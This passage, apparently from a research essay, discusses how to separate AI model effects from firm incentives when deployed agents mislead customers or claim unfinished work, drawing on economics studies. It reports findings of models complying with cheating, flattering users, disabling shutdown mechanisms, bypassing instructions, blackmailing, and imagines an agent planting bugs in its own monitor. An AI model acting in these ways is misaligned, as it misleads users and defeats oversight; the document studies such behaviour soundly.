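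One unusual model can also distort a developer's average. Meta had the worst average for false balance (treating a weak position as though it were as well supported as a strong one), but without one small Llama model it would have ranked third instead of fifth. Researchers comparing developers should publish each model's result as well as the average.

### Why a new version is not a fresh draw

One explanation for the similarity is that models share components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this hypothesis to Bommasani and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that systems built on the same model or data would tend to fail the same people. Developers may train on much of the same text. They can also use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers and can pass traits between companies' models. Many open models also descend from the same published weights. *PhyloLM* (2024)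 shows that researchers can recover known family relationships between models just by comparing their output.

The causes of similarity among leading models remain unclear. Hossain and colleagues tested whether preference training, which rewards a model for choosing the better of two answers, makes models' errors more alike. In small open models, the correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so preference training alone does not seem to be enough to make errors more similar.

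Successive models from one developer can share data, code, staff and methods, and sometimes one model starts from the weights of another. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer for this reason. If a developer releases four versions in a year and all four mislead customers, the four cases may have a single shared cause and so may not be independent evidence.

Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. If ten languages inherited a feature from one ancestor, they are not ten independent examples of it. Linguists usually correct for this by giving each language family its own constant, but *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that this ignores branches within a family and assumes that languages are as closely related in one family as in another. Affonso's results suggest that the second assumption would fail for AI developers. Linguists increasingly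 use family trees instead, but a tree of AI models would miss distillation between rival companies.

Similar versions can still be useful in pairs. Suppose several developers each offer one version trained the old way and one trained the new way. Comparing the two versions within each developer removes whatever they share. If the new training has no effect and the developers are independent, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With five developers, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06, and with six it is 2 ÷ 64, or about 0.03.

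Comparing a model with its upgrade is a poor test of a training method because developers usually change the data, the model's size and the training method together. For a cleaner test, each developer could train two copies from the same starting weights, changing only the training method, and have firms randomly assign customers to one or the other.

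## What data connect a deployed model to a firm's conduct?

No public dataset appears to record which model a firm used, what the firm rewarded and how its agent then behaved, but several sources contain some of this information. Public software projects come closest, and researchers have used them to study a forced change of model.

### The minimum record

The regression uses monthly rates, but the records behind them should cover individual contacts, because a firm can change its model or its targets in the middle of a month. At the streaming company, each contact would need these fields:

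| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and team | Streaming company, cancellations team | The habits of a model's buyers look like the model's own |
| Date and time | 14 March, 10:32 | Nobody can tell which contacts came before a switch |
| Task | Cancellation involving two contracts | Difficult cases look like misconduct |
| Model snapshot and host | Dated version of model X, bought through cloud A | An unannounced update looks like a change at the firm |
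| Scaffold version | System prompt 41, refund filter on | The filter's effect goes to the model |
| Incentive in force | $5 per saved cancellation | The firm effect has no link to rewards |
| Conduct | The agent invented a notice period | There is nothing to explain |

The firm's name can be a pseudonym, as long as every source uses the same one. The records must also include contacts in which the agent behaved well. Otherwise the researcher can count misleading statements but can't calculate their rate.

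### Surveys and developers' usage reports

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Over the winter, the bureau asked a longer set of questions about business functions and workers' tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) used the answers to estimate that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

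The survey's public results are combined across groups of firms, so they cannot show what one firm did after changing its model. Comparisons over time also require care because the survey question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". A researcher who compared October with December could mistake the effect of the broader question for a rise in adoption.

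The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has proposed that another Census survey ask what firms spend on AI agents, customer-facing chatbots and access to outside models. The answers would identify firms that rely heavily on agents. For researchers to estimate model effects, the survey would also have to ask which models the firms use.

AI developers know which model answered each request. Earlier editions of Anthropic's Economic Index sampled conversations from a single week, but the June edition samples them every day (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic publishes monthly totals for its chat products and for businesses' direct use of its API. A classifier labels what each conversation produced and rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself.

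One of its results resembles a row of the two-by-two table. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy than chat sessions did. Claude Code also used the larger Opus models in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% of chat sessions. When Anthropic compared only Sonnet sessions, the gap was still 0.26 points, so most of the gap seems to come from the product and how people use it. Comparing employers instead of products in the same way would begin to separate firm effects from model effects, but outsiders cannot do this with monthly totals.

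Another edition, *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, 2025), covers business customers' automated use of Claude and was released with the underlying data. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) measured how often Claude succeeded at its tasks by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts. This is an inexpensive way to measure conduct, but comparing rival developers' models would require a neutral grader. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) covers consumer accounts, so it provides little data on firms.

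API marketplaces can follow the same customer from one developer's models to another's. The OpenRouter and Azure records that Demirer and colleagues used show how much a customer used each model and when. Researchers can date a switch far better with these records than with Ramp's payment data, but the records count tokens and don't measure how the agent treated anyone. OpenRouter publishes totals for each model, but researchers need the marketplace's cooperation to study individual customers.

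### Contracts, complaints and incidents

Government contracts, company reports, customers' complaints and reports of AI failures were all designed for other purposes. Each has some of the fields:

| Source | What it holds | What it lacks | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal contract records | Agency, supplier, date, price | Often the model, always the conduct | Anyone |
| Companies' annual reports | Firm, year, sometimes the supplier | Model, scaffold, conduct | Anyone |
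| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complaints | Firm, date, product, often the customer's account | Model, and whether a person or an agent was at fault | Anyone |
| AI Incident Database | Date, alleged developer and deployer, news reports | Incentives, and the number of uneventful contacts | Anyone |
| Incident reports required by law | Details of serious failures | Ordinary misconduct | Mainly regulators |

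Complaints could serve as an outcome if the date a firm switched models is known, but a switch to a more honest model could increase them. A customer who believes a false statement about a notice period has no reason to complain, while one who gets an honest refusal may be angry enough to do so.

Comparing models' incident rates from an incident database requires knowing how many contacts each model handled, and usually only the developers and hosts know this. Suppose news reports link model X to 20 incidents and model Y to 5. If X handled 100 million contacts and Y handled 10 million, Y's rate is two and a half times as high. Even with correct totals, the rates would not be comparable, because journalists pay more attention to famous companies.

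Legal reporting duties cover much graver matters than refunds. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health or property. It also requires reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised summaries instead. New York has passed a similar law. Regulators could use such reports to investigate rare and dangerous conduct, but firms would almost never have to report an invented cancellation rule.

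### Why public code is the best starting point

Many software projects keep their code in public repositories on GitHub. A developer or an AI agent saves changes as a commit and proposes adding them to the project through a pull request, which has a written description. Anyone can later compare the description with the code, much as the auditor compares the support agent's statements with the company's terms.

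*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by August 2025. A later release has 7.7 million, up to the end of March 2026. Anyone can download the data, which give the repository, developer, date and agent for each pull request. For projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), they also include reviews and the code changes. The main fields name the agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, but not the version of the model inside it.

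By default, Claude Code adds a line to each commit naming Claude as co-author, and the line often names the model too. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) covers 7.8 million such commits by 185,517 authors. Some repositories also contain files of instructions that developers wrote for their agents, with a date for each change. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) links such files to 148,519 commits in 3,392 repositories. Researchers can therefore often recover the model and part of the scaffold.

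### A feasible study: do agents claim work they have not done?

A suitable outcome is the share of pull requests whose description lists a change that the code does not contain. For example, an agent might write that it added tests when it changed no test files.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) built a rough version of this measure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They scored how well each pull request's description matched the amount of code changed, the types of file and the kind of task, and flagged 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%). They also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, found in 45% of these, was claiming a change that had not been made.

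Descriptions were flagged as mismatched in 8.7% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 0.4% of those by Devin, another agent. Because this compares products, the scaffold could explain much of the difference. Developers accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's flagged pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some of Copilot's mismatches may be plans that its software posted before the work began.

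A researcher can compare models within one scaffold by using the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which a US export control directive made unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days after its launch with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Among the first group's pull requests with a Claude co-author line, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and most named Opus 4.8 instead. After Fable 5 returned, the share recovered to only 27%.

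Hua's outcome was whether a pull request was merged, meaning accepted into the project, within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Merging is a poor measure of conduct, though. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors had merged 95% themselves, usually within half an hour, and over 90% got merged whichever model was available. But the design would work equally well with false claims as the outcome:

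1. Find developers whose commits named Fable 5 before the suspension, and others who used Opus 4.8 throughout.
2. Sample their pull requests from the periods before, during and after the suspension, including those that name no model.
3. Hide the model's name and have graders compare every description with the code.
4. Fit the equation below, and use the weeks before Fable 5's launch as a placebo test.

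y_idrt = α_dr + τ_t + β × (Fable 5 available to developer d on day t) + ε_idrt

Here y is 1 if pull request i contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, α_dr is a constant for developer d's work in repository r, and τ_t is a constant for day t. The availability term is 1 only for developers who had adopted Fable 5, and only while they could use it. This term does not depend on which tasks they gave the model.

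As with the cloud provider that added a model, the researcher has to divide β by the share of work that moved. Fable 5's share of these developers' pull requests averaged 54 percentage points higher across the two periods of access than during the suspension. If the rate of false claims fell by 0.5 percentage points when the developers had access, the implied gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would be 0.5 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.9 percentage points.

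### How much data would it take?

Suppose one model makes false claims in 2% of pull requests and the other in 1%. By the formula used earlier for coding agents' runs, a direct comparison with perfect grading requires about 2,400 pull requests per model. Comparing periods of access instead multiplies this by 1 ÷ 0.54², or about 3.4, to roughly 8,000 per period.

Automatic grading further increases the number of pull requests needed. Gong and colleagues' method caught only 55% of the mismatched descriptions in a hand-checked sample. If it also wrongly flagged 0.4% of accurate ones, true rates of 2% and 1% would be measured as about 1.5% and 0.9%, and the study would need about 22,000 pull requests per period. It would be better to have software flag doubtful descriptions and people check them, along with a random sample of the rest. The researcher should also measure the grader's errors separately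 for each model, since mismatches may be harder to detect when a model writes vaguely.

Hua's sample had 5,878 merged pull requests from the Fable 5 developers across all periods, which is probably too few for this outcome. The sample is small because Hua found the pull requests through GitHub's search, which covers descriptions, and only about 1% of merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model also named it in the description. Reading the commits would yield many more, but this would be slow because GitHub does not offer each pull request's commits in bulk.

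Reading commits would also reduce a selection problem. Among the Fable 5 developers, 16.5% of pull requests had any Claude line in the description during the launch period, compared with 6.7% during the suspension and 8.1% afterwards. Developers may have selectively credited the new model on their best work. Other flaws would remain. Developers can edit an agent's description before posting it. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. And because Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8, its name on a commit does not prove it did all the work.

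### The incentive is the hardest part to see

Even a perfect version of this study would compare two models from one developer, mostly among individuals managing their own projects. To learn about firms, the researcher would have to restrict the study to repositories that companies own and then find out what those companies reward.

Public records give only limited evidence of a firm's conduct. Of 316 repositories Russo examined, 169 had a file of instructions for agents, but only 7 had a stated rule about agents' contributions in force when they received one. Neither the instructions nor the rules would record a bonus for finishing more tasks or a manager's deadline.

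Instructions with known dates allow a narrower test. Suppose a company adds "every change must include tests" to its instructions in May. If false claims about tests then rise from 1% to 3% while false claims about documentation stay at 1%, the new rule is a plausible cause. Repeating the comparison with a second model would show whether the two models respond differently. This test would give evidence about instructions, which are part of the incentive system, but not about financial incentives.

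### What studies of pricing software did without adoption records

Economists faced the same gap in the data when they studied whether pricing software raises prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) had detailed price records for German petrol stations but no list of which stations had bought the software, which became widely available in 2017. To infer which stations had adopted it, they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed at about the same time.

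The outcome was the station's profit margin, which the study had not used to infer adoption. The 2020 version of the study estimated that margins rose by 9% after adoption at stations with local competitors and did not rise at stations without them. In markets with two stations, it estimated that margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did.

Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, instead collected American property managers' decisions to adopt pricing software by hand and matched them to apartment records. Managers who used the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps. The study also found evidence of coordination among users and estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent. Using documents avoids guessing adoption from behaviour, but it misses firms that never announced anything,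 and the announcement date may not be the date of first use.

Wrong labels usually shrink the estimate. If the errors are unrelated to conduct:

measured effect = true effect × (share of labelled adopters who adopted − share of labelled non-adopters who adopted)

If 80% of the firms labelled as users of model X actually use it, and so do 10% of the others, a true gap of 3 points appears as 3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.1 points. Labelling errors can also make the gap look too large. A new manager might start changing prices more often and raise margins in the same week, and the study would attribute both changes to the software.

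Inferring that a firm switched AI models from a change in its conduct would be circular. A researcher who dated switches by sudden falls in misleading statements would be certain to find that switching reduces them. Researchers need separate evidence of the switch, such as the style of the agent's text or the results of tests that detect altered models.

Labelling errors can be large in public code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods. Searching for its bot account alone found 3.3% of them. A census of pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed Claude Code use, while a search of commits missed nearly all the projects using OpenAI's Codex. If 30% of projects used Claude Code and a study missed 79% of those, about a quarter of the projects it labelled as non-users would actually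 be users.

Even combined detection methods miss some agents. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report strong signs of undetected agent use in new projects. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tests detectors for unsigned agent work on 7.8 million commits. Such detectors could find more of the missed agents, but if they detect polished code more easily than careless code, agents will look more careful than they are.

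### Who holds the missing link?

The deploying firm holds most of the minimum record, including the transcripts, targets and prompts, but it may not know when a supplier changed the model. The developer knows exactly which model snapshot was used but not what the firm rewards. A cloud host can see which customer used which model but may have no right to read the conversations.

Suppliers of finished agents may be best placed to provide these data. A company like Sierra writes much of the scaffold, serves many firms and, where it charges by results, knows at least one of the rewards. If it also runs different models for different clients, its records could supply most of the data the regression needs.

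Privacy law and customer contracts restrict what these companies can share, and many firms regard their prompts and suppliers as trade secrets. Liability also discourages disclosure. If a streaming company measures how often its agent misleads customers, the customers' lawyers could use the results as evidence against it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that agents carry an identifier showing that an AI system is acting and, where appropriate, which system it is. If the identifier also included the snapshot, the scaffold version and a pseudonym for the firm, researchers could date switches without guessing. Claude Code's co-author line is a simple example, and Hua's study depended on it. Developers can turn the line off, so it gives a selected sample, as any voluntary identifier would. Researchers would still need other data to identify the firm's incentives and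 measure its conduct.

For those fields, researchers need access to confidential records. The EU's Digital Services Act provides a precedent by requiring the largest online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks, but it does not cover the logs of a firm's support agent. Private linking is technically possible. For its June report, Anthropic connected about 9,700 people's survey answers to up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions.

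An independent body could do the same for firms. Each firm would report its targets and the dates they changed, developers would supply the snapshot behind each conversation, and one grader would score a random sample of transcripts inside a secure system that released only estimates. Several developers would have to take part, because one developer's records don't cover how the same firm's agent behaved on a rival's model. Firms with the least to hide might be the most likely to volunteer, so a regulator would probably have to make participation compulsory to get a fair sample.

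## What would a model effect reveal about a model's goals?

Suppose a regulator collects these records and the estimate passes every check. Model X misleads in 3 more contacts per hundred than model Y, and misleading contacts fall by the predicted amount when firms replace X with Y. Several explanations other than X trying to deceive people could account for the same 3-point difference, and some tendencies would not appear in the estimate at all.

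The answer also depends on what counts as a goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* treats a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. By that standard, a model effect that holds at thousands of firms nearly qualifies as a motivation. A stricter definition requires the model to look for another route when someone blocks the first. Two models that invent notice periods could produce identical transcripts until a firm installs a filter that catches the inventions. After that, a model with only a habit of inventing them would mislead fewer customers, while a model trying to prevent cancellations might start hiding the refund terms instead.

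### Did the executive impose the style, or did the board want it?

Bertrand and Schoar had a similar problem with executives. Suppose two companies each buy more rivals under the same executive. The executive may have imposed a personal taste for acquisitions on boards too weak to resist, or both boards may have wanted to expand and hired someone known for it. The executive's fixed effect is the same in both cases, but only the first suggests that something has gone wrong, because the boards didn't choose the strategy and it may harm the companies.

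Bertrand and Schoar found inconclusive evidence that deliberate matching did not fully explain the executives' effects. If boards were choosing executives to suit the company's current needs, measured conditions such as size and profitability should capture some of those needs. Leaving these conditions out of the regression should have made the executives' effects larger, but they barely changed. Executives associated with more acquisitions and higher overheads also tended to be associated with lower returns on assets. Companies with large shareholders, who have good reason to watch the management, tended to have executives with better effects on returns.

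A firm that uses model X may not know that the model invents notice periods, or may have chosen it because it prevents more cancellations. In the first case, showing managers the transcripts might be enough to make them switch models. In the second, they would probably look for another model that does the same, so a regulator would have to change what the firm gains from this behavior. The 3-point model effect cannot distinguish the two cases, but the firm's response to an audit might.

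### A tendency that every model shares

The method measures only differences between models, so it misses any disposition they all share. Suppose training makes model X tend to mislead in 8% of contacts and model Y in 5%, and a firm's targets add 4 percentage points with either model. The firm's rate is then 12% with X and 9% with Y. The comparison shows the 3-point gap, but the 5 points the models share are included in the estimate for the firm or the overall baseline.

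A comparison with people can reveal a tendency that models share. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people and four older models to report die rolls on someone else's behalf, where higher numbers earned that person more money. When the instructions amounted to a request to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, so a study of those three models alone would have found no difference between them. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests in this task and a similar one about taxes, although the researchers paid them to comply.

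Flattery may be another shared tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. In one test, the models took the user's side in 51% of disputes where an online community had blamed the user. The human rate in that test was zero because the researchers had selected only disputes with that verdict, so the size of a gap depends on which people provide the baseline. Shared tendencies can also be harmless. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models were less prone than people to most of the economic biases it measured.

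A firm's former staff could provide a baseline if the regression treated them as one more model. If staff misled 4% of customers under the same targets, X's effect would be 8 points relative to staff and Y's would be 5. But firms employ different people, so this baseline would vary between firms. A bonus that staff can spend may also affect them differently than a target in its instructions affects a model. Staff are also not a standard of honesty, as the complaints against AOL suggest.

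Older software, such as a scripted cancellation menu, provides a clearer baseline because it contains only sentences that the firm wrote or bought, so a model cannot be responsible for anything false in them. If replacing the menu with model X raises the misleading rate from 4% to 12% on the same kind of request, the extra 8 points came with the change to X. But menus usually handled simple requests and passed the rest to staff, so this comparison would provide little evidence about difficult cases.

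The lowest rates in the data also help limit how large Y's tendency to mislead could be. If Y misleads in only 1% of contacts at some firm, it cannot have a 5-point tendency there unless the firm is suppressing it, for example with a filter. The researcher should have people check the grading of those contacts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that models' ratings of classroom transcripts agreed more with one another than with experts' ratings, so an AI grader might overlook false statements that other models tend to make.

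### Skill, caution or misunderstanding

Bertrand and Schoar asked whether differences between executives reflected their preferences, skills or opinions, and left most of the answer to later research. Differences between AI models have at least as many possible explanations, and X could differ from Y without having a goal of deceiving anyone. X may get confused when a customer has several contracts, or may read "retain the customer" as permission to bend the terms. Y may be more cautious and pass doubtful cases to staff.

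A low rate of misconduct can be just as ambiguous. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, distinguish between models that refuse to do harm and models whose responses never reach a resolution. In simplified form:

harmful rate = share of cases resolved × share of resolved cases that are harmful

A model that resolves every case and does harm in 10% of them has the same overall harm rate, 10%, as a model that resolves half its cases and does harm in 20% of those. If an upgrade lets the second model resolve every case and changes nothing else, its overall harm rate will double.

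Researchers can test some of these explanations directly. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that many models chose harmful actions to reach a business goal, and it tested whether the models recognised the harm. People and models rated pairs of options on a scale where 1 meant that the option serving the business goal was much more harmful than the alternative and 4 meant that the two were equally harmful. People averaged 2.14, and the models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99, so failure to recognise harm is a poor explanation for those choices. But a model can identify harm when asked and still misunderstand what the user wants.

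*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a plausible innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

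The same researchers found a more stable motive in Kimi K2 Thinking, which they asked to add an automatic check to some software. Existing errors blocked the task, and in 13% of runs Kimi worked around them, against its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work, it showed no sign of trying to hide the shortcut. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi has a real disposition towards options that take less effort, but does not establish that Kimi believed it was acting against the user's wishes.

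The streaming company's auditor could check whether X's errors favor the company or its customers. If X is just confused about refunds, it should sometimes promise customers money they are not owed. If nearly all its false statements save the company money, confusion is less likely. The auditor still wouldn't know whether X understood that the company's managers would disapprove.

### Does a bad incentive clear the model?

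Suppose models X and Y both mislead in 1% of contacts when the firm does not reward retention. With the reward, X's rate rises to 12% and Y's to 3%, so the reward adds 11 points under X but only 2 under Y. The other 9 points require both X and the reward. Replacing X with Y or removing the reward would prevent them, and the data don't determine how to divide the blame between the model and the firm. Someone who studied only X might blame the firm for the whole increase, since X rarely misleads without the reward.

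Readiness to follow a bad incentive is therefore a disposition too. According to So, the response to profit targets is also a failure of alignment, meaning the models act in ways their developers and users did not intend. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to maximise profit raised by 8.3 points the share of judgments that dismissed a risk, while an equally forceful instruction about safety had almost no effect. If the models were simply following instructions, So argues, the safety instruction should have changed their judgments too. But the company policies in every version already told the models to alert the board to worrying safety trends. The safety instruction may have had little effect because it mostly repeated them.

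The best defence of such a model is that firms need agents that follow instructions. An agent that ignored its targets whenever it disagreed with them would create other risks. If a model responds strongly to incentives, the firm can also stop the misconduct by changing what it rewards. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, the most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions.

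This defence works for a firm that wants honest answers and has chosen its targets badly, but it does little for the customers of a firm that is happy with the results. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests models in cases where a company's interests conflict with the law, and it treats willingness to serve the company as a gap in the model's training.

### The developer's incentives are in the model

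Developers have commercial incentives of their own, and training can build these into a model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that wants to keep its users may therefore have little reason to train flattery out.

User feedback can have the same effect without any decision by the developer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found flattery in all five assistants it tested. It also found that human raters, and the programs developers train to imitate them, sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. *Position* (2026) argues that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing.

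So the model effect may partly reflect the incentives of a second company, the model's developer. The streaming company's targets apply only while the model works there, but the effects of the developer's incentives are in the weights and remain when the model is used elsewhere. Similarly, an executive who learned to cut costs under a demanding first employer could keep the habit in every later job. That habit would fit Bertrand and Schoar's definition of style as conduct that persists across jobs, and they did not rule out that managers develop their style over time.

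Whatever the origin of X's flattery, the streaming company cannot remove it from the weights by changing its own bonuses, so a complaint based on the estimate correctly goes to the developer. But the estimate does not show whether the developer made a mistake or profited from the flattery, which matters to a regulator deciding between technical advice and a fine. If all developers compete for the same users, their models may also all flatter users in the same way, and comparing the models will not reveal it.

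### When models help set the targets

A filter that a firm adds for one model can stay in place after the model is replaced and become part of the firm effect. The same is true of a target that a model helped to set. Suppose a firm uses model X to answer customers and to summarise complaints for managers. The summaries play down the complaints, so managers raise the retention target, and the misleading rate rises by 4 points. A year later the firm replaces X with Y but keeps the target, so the 4-point increase remains.

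Experiments suggest how this could happen. In So's experiment, models were less likely to recommend alerting the board when they had a profit target, and they rated the same hazards as less severe. A board that relied on their reports would set its targets with less information about the risks. Flattering advice can affect managers' judgment more directly. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering model rated themselves as about 25% more in the right than people who talked to a more critical one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Neither experiment followed a real firm as it set its targets.

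Bertrand and Schoar mention a theory with a similar implication for executives, in which good managers gain more freedom from their boards and use it to change how their companies are governed. A rule changed this way could outlast the manager and look like a habit of the company.

None of this makes the estimate wrong for a firm deciding what to do now. Lowering the target would remove the 4 points regardless of who or what proposed it. To find out how much influence models have had, a researcher would need dated records of how managers chose each target, and could then compare firms that used X for management reports with firms that used it only to answer customers.

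### Is a good forecast enough?

A firm can forecast the effect of switching models without knowing the models' goals. If the estimate is sound, replacing X with Y should lower the misleading rate by about 3 points at similar firms, whether X is devious, confused or badly trained. Any tendency that both models share will remain after the switch, and the forecast already allows for that. A firm can also predict what would happen if it ended the retention reward, provided it has a sound estimate of how each model responds to incentives.

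Arguably, this is all a remedy requires. A customer who pays for an extra month loses the same amount whatever the reason for the false statement. Investigating the reason is also slow and often inconclusive, so a firm that waited for certainty about its agent's motives might delay the remedy for a long time. In a comment on *why did my model do that*, one of the investigators wrote that confusion about the user's intent fitted all the evidence on OpenAI's o3 model, but that the evidence was "far from conclusive".

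The objection is that some remedies work only for some causes of bad behavior. Aditya and Gerson, in *why did my model do that*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that holds risky changes for human approval may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it may find a way around the filter. The agent's past rate of planting bugs is the same in both cases, so we can't use that rate to predict whether the filter will work.

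A model's conduct can change sharply with circumstances even when it has no hidden motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and was very hard to stop with instructions, but mostly stopped cheating when it played against a human. In another experiment, removing one instruction, which told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation meant for its goals, cut its rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%. Jaipersaud and Creager found that rates of harmful action also changed when models could use tools or see only part of their situation. A forecast based on a model's conduct in one of these settings could have been badly wrong in another.

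A model that behaved well only under observation would be even harder to predict. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, particularly if a system has reason to hide them. But it argues that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the most catastrophic scenarios require. How seriously to take the possibility of such concealment therefore depends partly on how capable and independent one expects future agents to be.

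The forecast is probably enough for a firm choosing between two support agents under targets that many similar firms already use. If the forecast is wrong, the firm will see this in the next month's transcripts and can switch back. A firm that plans to let its agent approve refunds without review, or rewrite its own instructions, has no comparable cases to learn from. It should first find out more about why the model misleads people, for instance by blocking one kind of false statement in a test and checking whether the model starts making another kind instead.
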